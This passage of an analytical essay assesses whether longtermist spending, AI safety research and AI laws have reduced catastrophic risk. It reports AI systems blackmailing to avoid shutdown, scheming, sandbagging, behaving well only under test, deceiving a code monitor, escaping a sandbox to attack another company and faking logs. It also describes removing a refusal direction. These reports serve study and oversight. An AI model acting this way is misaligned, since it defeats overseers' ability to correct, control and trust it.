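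Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities invented twelve $100 million projects and asked how good each would have to be to compete with malaria nets or campaigns to free hens from cages. To avoid relying on a vast future, she counted only people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. She varied the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the effect, and how much damage the project does if it backfires. The table shows five of the twelve.

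| Project | Chance it lowers risk | Chance it raises risk | Average basis points removed per $1 billion | Years of healthy life per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9% | 0.2 | 13 |
| 5 | 50% | 41% | 1.5 | 200 |
| 7 | 81% | 9% | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 11% | 9% | 6.9 | 806 |
| 11 | 81% | 9% | 567 | 67,125 |

Malaria nets give about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000 in the same model. A project therefore has to remove about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as nets. Cage-free campaigns give the equivalent of 1,132 years with Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, or 73 with much lower estimates. On the higher figure, these campaigns beat every project except 10, 11 and 12, which Duffy considered implausible.

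Projects 7 and 9 look almost equally good on average, and both have a 9% chance of making things worse. But project 9 usually does nothing. Its value depends on a small chance of a very large success, and a large failure is nearly as likely. When Duffy gave extra weight to the worst results, project 7 kept most of its value, while project 9 became worse than doing nothing. People who agree on every probability may therefore still disagree about a project like 9, only because some mind doing harm more than others.

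The model shows what a project would need to achieve but contains no evidence that any real project does so. Duffy assumed that all twelve do more good than harm on average, which is one of the main things sceptics doubt. She also acknowledged that many of her inputs were guesses or judgement calls.

These estimates differ widely between evaluators when converted to the same unit. They cover different periods and use different definitions, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

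| Benchmark | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Sempere's lower threshold | $5.4 million |
| AI safety research, by Sempere's median estimate | $27 million |
| AI safety work, by the philanthropy website's estimate | $120 million |
| Resilient-food pilot, by Buhl's estimate | $260 million |
| The bar Buhl used for a worthwhile project | $500 million |
| Ten times as good as malaria nets, in Duffy's model | $670 million |
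| Sempere's upper threshold | $3 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's least valuable spending | $20 billion |

The last figure comes from an estimate, cited by ALLFED's researchers, that the foundation's last dollar reduces risk at a rate of $200 trillion per world saved. By Sempere's upper threshold, nobody should fund such work. His lower threshold is equivalent to removing 185 basis points of risk per $1 billion, while Duffy called a project that removed 72 implausible. A charity could therefore pass one evaluator's test and fail another's even if both agreed on what it had done.

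### What funders judge instead

Donors who can't rely on such figures often look at how a fund makes decisions. Townsend (2023) took this approach in *Evaluation report*, which he wrote for Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate more. He assessed the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the advisory firm Longview Philanthropy runs to support projects that reduce global catastrophic risks.

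Townsend looked at whether Longview had a wide network for finding projects, consulted experts, explained how each grant was supposed to work, and checked whether another funder would have paid anyway. The last point mattered because the fund says that many of its grants go to projects that would have found money elsewhere. The benefit of a donation may then come from freeing another funder's money for something else, and a list of the fund's grants won't show what that was.

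He thought the process was sound, but his evidence was limited. He and a colleague had about ten working days between them to evaluate each organisation, including planning and discussion. They saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or grant investigations, and only one case in which Longview had considered a project thoroughly and not funded it. Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, since it had started the fund the year before and was managing the fund's communications. It stopped managing them partway through the evaluation to reduce the conflict.

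Townsend then compared the fund with the Long-Term Future Fund and found no clear reason to prefer either. Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split the money in its own risk fund equally between them. Judging a fund by its process probably excludes careless funders, but Townsend noted that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

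## Has research on AI safety made AI less dangerous?

Research on AI safety is especially hard to judge because the AI systems people fear are more capable than any that researchers can test their methods on. A training method that makes today's models honest may fail on a model that can mislead the people who check its answers, or that behaves well only while somebody is testing it.

Employers face a mild version of this problem when they hire an accountant on probation. Six months of honest bookkeeping is good evidence that an accountant is trustworthy if they wouldn't know how to hide a theft, but much weaker evidence if they would and also know when the probation ends.

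An outsider can confirm that a method reduced lying in current models without learning much about whether it would prevent a catastrophe. Researchers can try the method on somewhat larger models than the ones they developed it on, which gives some idea of whether it will keep working. But nobody can safely test it on a model capable of causing a catastrophe, because the model might cause one if the method failed.

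### Training AI on people's preferences

One person who answered the 2022 forum question credited AI safety researchers with getting developers to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sooner. It is the field's most widely used product. Before RLHF, developers trained language models mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet, which made them fluent but not reliably helpful. If someone asked such a model how to treat a burn, it might reply with more questions about burns, because people often post questions in lists. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. RLHF uses those judgements in three steps:

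1. People look at two answers from the model to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. Developers train the original model, by trial and error, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the usual version, if two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). With scores of 3 and 1, that is about 88%. If people keep choosing the second answer, training brings the scores closer together and eventually reverses their order.

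The third step normally penalizes the model for drifting too far from how it wrote before, because a model trained hard to score well can find answers that nobody wants. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Paul Christiano's story of a model that OpenAI had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and that described a wedding party whatever the prompt.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips in less than an hour. OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and described the result, InstructGPT, in 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.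 OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way, and other developers soon used RLHF or a similar method.

So nobody doubts that developers adopted the method. People disagree about its sign.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He never thought RLHF was a complete solution, since people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and a model might act against them too quickly for anyone to correct it. But he thought researchers needed to get this simple method working before they could study how it fails or build better ones. Debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer to help a person judge it, uses many of the same components. Before 2017, he recalled, most researchers thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical,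 so they weren't interested in its deeper problems.

The main criticism of RLHF is that it made AI more useful and profitable, which hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano thought this effect was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it was profitable. He also expected any delay to be partly undone later, because people would keep underestimating AI and then rush to catch up. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

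A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. The commenter thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect like an extra $10 billion of investment in AI research. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal. He thought ChatGPT had taken off mainly because it was easy to use and conversational, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

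Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing once they compared numbers. The commenter guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

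Suppose an extra year to prepare would cut the existential risk from AI by 1 percentage point, or 100 basis points. (This figure is invented.) On the commenter's estimates, RLHF shortened the time to prepare by at least 4 to 8 weeks, which would add about 8 to 15 basis points of risk. Christiano's guess about his own work implies an increase of around 1 basis point. RLHF would count as a success only if it removed more risk than it added, and Christiano gave no comparable figure for its benefits.

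The commenter also noticed a tension between justifying work on RLHF by saying that it might not happen otherwise and dismissing the harm by saying that somebody else would have done it. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, its inventors are responsible for only a year of its benefits and harms. Christiano answered that somebody was always going to do it, and that doing it was still valuable.

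Soon afterwards, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, began threatening and insulting users. The commenter took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was commercially hopeless, but this inference relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Christiano found a different objection more compelling, which was that safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent those years on something else. Most of the follow-up work he had hoped for, such as debate, didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected it to start working on models about 100 times smaller than it turned out to need. If this objection holds, much of the benefit he claimed came too early to be useful.

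RLHF also rewards answers that people approve of, even when those answers are flattering or confidently wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. Flattery is easy to notice, but if a model writes 100,000 lines of code that no reviewer fully understands, RLHF can only teach it to write code that looks right.

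RLHF has clearly made ordinary chatbots better behaved. Whether it has made a catastrophe less likely depends on how much later methods benefit from it and how much time was lost because of it, and nobody has measured either.

### Testing models for deception

Developers can't assume that training has worked, so they also test their models. Some tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as knowing enough to help somebody build a biological weapon. A model that gives correct instructions has the knowledge, but one that fails may lack it, may have been prompted badly, or may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

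Other tests look for dangerous behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that a man who planned to shut the models down was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him 96% of the time, and several models from other companies did so about 80% of the time or more. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for such problems during training, and that the assessment found this one.

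Testing lowers the risk only if someone acts on the result, by retraining the model or by holding back a release, as has happened since. Testing also has to keep up with new models. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an attempt, with OpenAI, to train models out of scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). The researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against deceptive or covert actions. They then ran 26 tests that differed from the training, including some where the models could lie, sabotage work or deliberately underperform.

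| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentioned a test before | Mentioned a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The fall in covert actions is large, but the last two columns make it harder to interpret. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. When the researchers varied whether o3 reasoned about being in a test, such reasoning reduced its covert actions. But o3's explicit mentions of being tested rose by about 2 percentage points, while its covert actions fell by more than 12. Test recognition could explain most of the improvement only if o3 often recognised tests without mentioning them.

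The problem will probably get worse. In a separate comparison, explicit mentions of being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run meant only to improve capabilities.

The researchers also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but further probing found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. Further training in skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. Nobody had trained the model to resist the anti-scheming training, though a more capable schemer might resist it. Apollo Research concluded that the method was not sufficient for future models.

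Later work has made good test results look less reassuring. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their commercial models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever a model predicts its grader will reward. A reward-seeking model could score very well on tests and behave quite differently when it predicts that its actions won't be graded.

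Sample size limits even an honest result. If a model does nothing wrong in 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. With a million uses a day, that would be about 300 failures a day.

### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers might be able to tell from a model's internals that it has recognised a test, even when its output doesn't mention one. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This gives developers a way to estimate how much of a good score comes from the model knowing that it is being tested.

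Interpretability researchers also found in 2024 that a single "direction" controlled refusal in 13 open models. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gave them the direction. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

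*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents have since used edits to this direction, along with further training, to make models harder to jailbreak, or trick into helping with something harmful. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, the agents adjusted a model's internal numbers while it was writing. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* explains that this nudged the model towards less sycophantic answers, which it was then trained on. The finding about refusal can also be misused, because anyone who can download a model can remove the direction and get a version that rarely refuses.

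Interpretability can also help find a fault that nobody has described. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams learned a lot from the training data, so interpretability deserves only part of the credit.

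These results are real, and other researchers can repeat some of them on open models. But the original researchers had either planted the fault or already knew what kind they were looking for, so the results don't show that the methods would find other kinds. A more capable model might represent a dangerous plan in a way that current methods don't detect.

### Safetywashing

Most safety research reports its progress as a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such scores measure safety or just general ability. Its title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

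First they gave 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Then they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A result of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and −100% would mean they were exactly reversed. In every row of the table, a higher score on the benchmark means a safer model.

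| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
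| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, students' scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests, have a correlation of about 82%. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability, so a company could have improved its results on them just by training a bigger model.

The improvement still has value when the match is close, since it is good if more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions. But safety researchers can't claim much credit for something that would have happened without them. The bottom rows are more worrying, because they suggest that progress in capability makes some dangers worse. The weapons result is unsurprising, because a model that can answer more biology questions can usually answer more of the dangerous ones too.

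*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) complicates earlier findings. It examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In one benchmark, a model reads records of other agents' actions and judges whether they were safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than 5 of the 21 models with valid results, even though all of them could at least partly tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

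On that same benchmark, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when the researchers scored models on both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe ones. The correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85 when they tested only nine models. Whether a benchmark looks like safetywashing can therefore depend on how researchers score it and which models they include.

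A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the same study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and doesn't count refusals separately. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did very badly on the benchmark that uses records of agents' actions.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only known risks that the designers had specified in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected, and only 2 looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Of the benchmarks, 79% relied mainly on pass rates, which count a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as equal failures unless someone adds a measure of severity.

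*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents, is more encouraging. It concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability far more than greater capability alone would predict. Such evidence can justify giving safety research some credit. The clearest way to get it is to compare the same model with and without a safety method, and check that the method improves safety while leaving the model's other abilities unchanged.

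### Automating the research

Chen and colleagues did this in August 2026, with AI agents as the researchers. Groups of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix one of ten faults at a time, such as deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, inventing facts or leaking private information. They worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the score for the other agents to build on. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

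Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect score it closed. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 91%, for example, would score 85%. The researchers combined the three to five benchmarks for each fault so that a method had to improve all of them to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own questions in training.

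The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, the treated model behaved better than the untreated one in conversations that an automated auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

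The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. Comparing the agents' best with the humans' average exaggerates the difference. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person must have closed most of the gap too. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best one.

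The experiment closest to the real problem used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, whereas Anthropic's usual training has to deal with many other faults. The two models were also nearly equal, scoring 156 and 158 on a capability index, whereas people may one day have to rely on a model to train a far more capable successor.

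The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI monitor that approved their code. None of these attempts became a winning method, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they were doing. The monitor that looked for cheating read the agents' reasoning, so a model that concealed its reasoning would be harder to catch.

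This is one of the more legible results in AI safety. The researchers published their code, the rules kept capability gains from passing as safety gains, and an outsider can rerun the winning methods on the same small models. The result shows that AI agents can quickly reduce faults people already know how to measure, but not that they can find faults nobody has thought to test for. The cryptographer Wei Dai has argued that fixing the visible problems may encourage developers to release models with hidden ones. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

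Chen and colleagues also worry about speed. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train on one processor. The worst faults may appear only when a model works alone for days, and each attempt would then need many long, expensive runs. Capabilities are easier to measure and improve, so safety research could keep getting better and still fall further behind.

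## Have AI laws and company safety rules reduced the risk?

A method that removes faults from AI models only helps if developers use it, and they also want to release their models before their competitors do. Supporters of AI laws and company safety rules hope these will make developers more careful. Some longtermists already count the laws as successes. For example, a list of 2025 achievements on the EA Forum included California's and New York's new laws on catastrophic risks from AI.

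### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers have to:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
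- summarise their risk assessments publicly when they release a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The law also protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. But the three causes it lists also worry people who study extinction: a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

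Longtermists helped to pass the law, but so did other groups. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the sponsors. The supporters include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory, as well as the California Democratic Party and the state's main union federation.

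California's AI safety law, SB 53, is a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53. The sponsors of SB 53 told legislators that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was a good argument for passing the law, but it also means the law can't have changed much at first. Its main benefit was to stop companies from quietly abandoning their voluntary practices.

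### Has any company acted differently?

Companies have published new documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI released in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers singles out the same four risks, so OpenAI probably wrote its framework with both SB 53 and the code in mind.

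The Midas Project, a watchdog that had supported SB 53, then found no tiers for any of OpenAI's three major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. It accused the company of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

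If a court agreed with the Midas Project, three maximum fines would come to $3 million. That is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and much less for OpenAI. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, also pointed out that companies only have to follow rules they choose themselves. A company can therefore avoid violations by committing to less in its framework.

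The law faced a more serious case in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills got out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to do better on the test. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

In August a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and the attack fell outside three of them because it killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.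 Supporters of the law could argue that the attack qualified because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, but the state evidently read the law differently. At the same hearing, the committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. The two organisations agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the earlier bill would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years.

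California has since used other laws against OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. California could have brought those claims even if nobody had campaigned for an AI safety law.

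The attack also changed what OpenAI asks of legislators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had once opposed SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI now wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two more bills on AI safeguards. SB 53 may therefore matter mostly because legislators could amend it quickly once something had gone wrong.

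### New York, Illinois and Europe

Other governments have passed similar laws, but most of the duties are too new to have changed much, or haven't started.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
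| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly January 2028 | 72 hours | $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York legislators Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. In the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Bores said they had defeated last-minute attempts by "AI oligarchs" to kill it. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is better than a 15-day one, but it makes no difference if officials decide that an incident falls outside the definition, as they did with the Hugging Face attack.

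New York has at least prepared to enforce its law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a portal where large developers must register, and a research centre that will test models independently and help review companies' frameworks. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

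Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits. An auditor could have noticed that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing before a watchdog did. But National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the audits and most other duties won't start until January 2028, because legislators delayed them by a year.

The Illinois House passed the state's bill by 110 votes to 0. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Secure AI supported it throughout, while the trade group TechNet objected to the audits. The governor signed it on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the attack can't explain OpenAI's support. A company may prefer similar state laws to different ones, especially if it already does most of what they require. WTOP News'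 *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. These laws could therefore become a national standard unless the federal government overrides them. President Trump has signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with EU law by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and in serious cases it can restrict a model or order its recall. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, or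 200 times the largest in New York. Most leading developers signed the code in 2025, though Meta refused. The risk categories in OpenAI's framework match the code's, which suggests that the code influences what companies write, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how they train or release models.

### Do companies keep their own rules?

These laws make a company's own safety framework legally binding, so their effect depends heavily on what the company puts in it. The best-known framework is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became capable enough to need stronger safeguards before they were ready.

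Company safety frameworks are one of the clearer cases of longtermist influence. The group that became METR helped develop the idea, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, promoted it under the name "if-then commitments". After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published their own frameworks.

The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. It therefore released the model with filters to block such requests and tighter security against theft. Anthropic might have added some of these measures anyway, but the policy had already committed it to them. However, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that hold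 the models.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

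A reasonable argument for the change is that if one developer stops and the others don't, the most dangerous models will still be built, perhaps by less careful companies. But Anthropic has always had close competitors, so the exception covers most situations where the promise would have mattered. The promise lasted 29 months, and there is no public record of Anthropic pausing because of it.

Other companies besides Anthropic have also weakened their rules. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, using the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks. Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. For 64% of significant changes, the company's own account of the revision either left out the change or was too vague to show what it was. Companies were less open about weakening commitments (70% unclear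 or unmentioned) than about strengthening them (52%).

The figures have limits. A change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another counts as a weakening. Dropping a minor reporting rule counts as much as dropping a promise to pause. A language model did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it independently by hand.

Anthropic is relatively open about changes to its policy. Since version 2.2 it has published a marked-up copy showing every change, so outsiders could easily see that Anthropic had removed its promise to pause. It is less open about the separate framework it wrote for regulators. That document lists the changes between four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the list.

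California requires companies to publish a justification when they significantly change a safety framework. Zhu argues that a justification only explains why a company changed its rules, and that regulators should also require a complete list of what changed. A list would make it easier to see when a company was undoing an earlier success, but it wouldn't prevent the company from doing so.

### Why did OpenAI stop?

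OpenAI made much larger sacrifices in the second half of 2026 than publishing a framework requires. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

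A few days later, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These are the clearest cases of safety problems changing a leading developer's plans. They also concern loss of control, which is closer to existential risk than most of what companies test for. But the August pause was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. Outsiders can't easily check that training stopped, or whether the extra weeks made the models safer.

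The training pauses seem to have been mainly a response to incidents. OpenAI had had a written safety framework since 2023, and Mission Local reports that the company noticed irregular activity by its agents in May. It did not pause training until July, when Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. Any company whose software had broken into another company would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, even if nobody worried about extinction.

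Longtermist work probably affected how OpenAI and others understood the incident. METR and Redwood Research had spent years studying how AI agents might evade controls, so they could investigate within weeks. Without that research, more people might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure.

The case for crediting safety work is stronger with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found the problem in tests before the public release, and it had those tests partly because researchers had argued for years that developers should look for this behaviour. But the company would probably have been less cautious if its agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

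### What have government testers changed?

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its researchers test new models for dangerous abilities and look for ways around their safeguards. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

Some government tests of AI systems have led to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described problems that British and American government testers had found in their systems. The British team had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and some of them led to engineering changes. Testers also found a general method for getting past Anthropic's filters, and the company redesigned part of its defences in response. The tests clearly changed the companies' behaviour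 on a problem that could matter for existential risk. But both accounts come from the companies, and it is unclear how long their own staff would have taken to find the same weaknesses.

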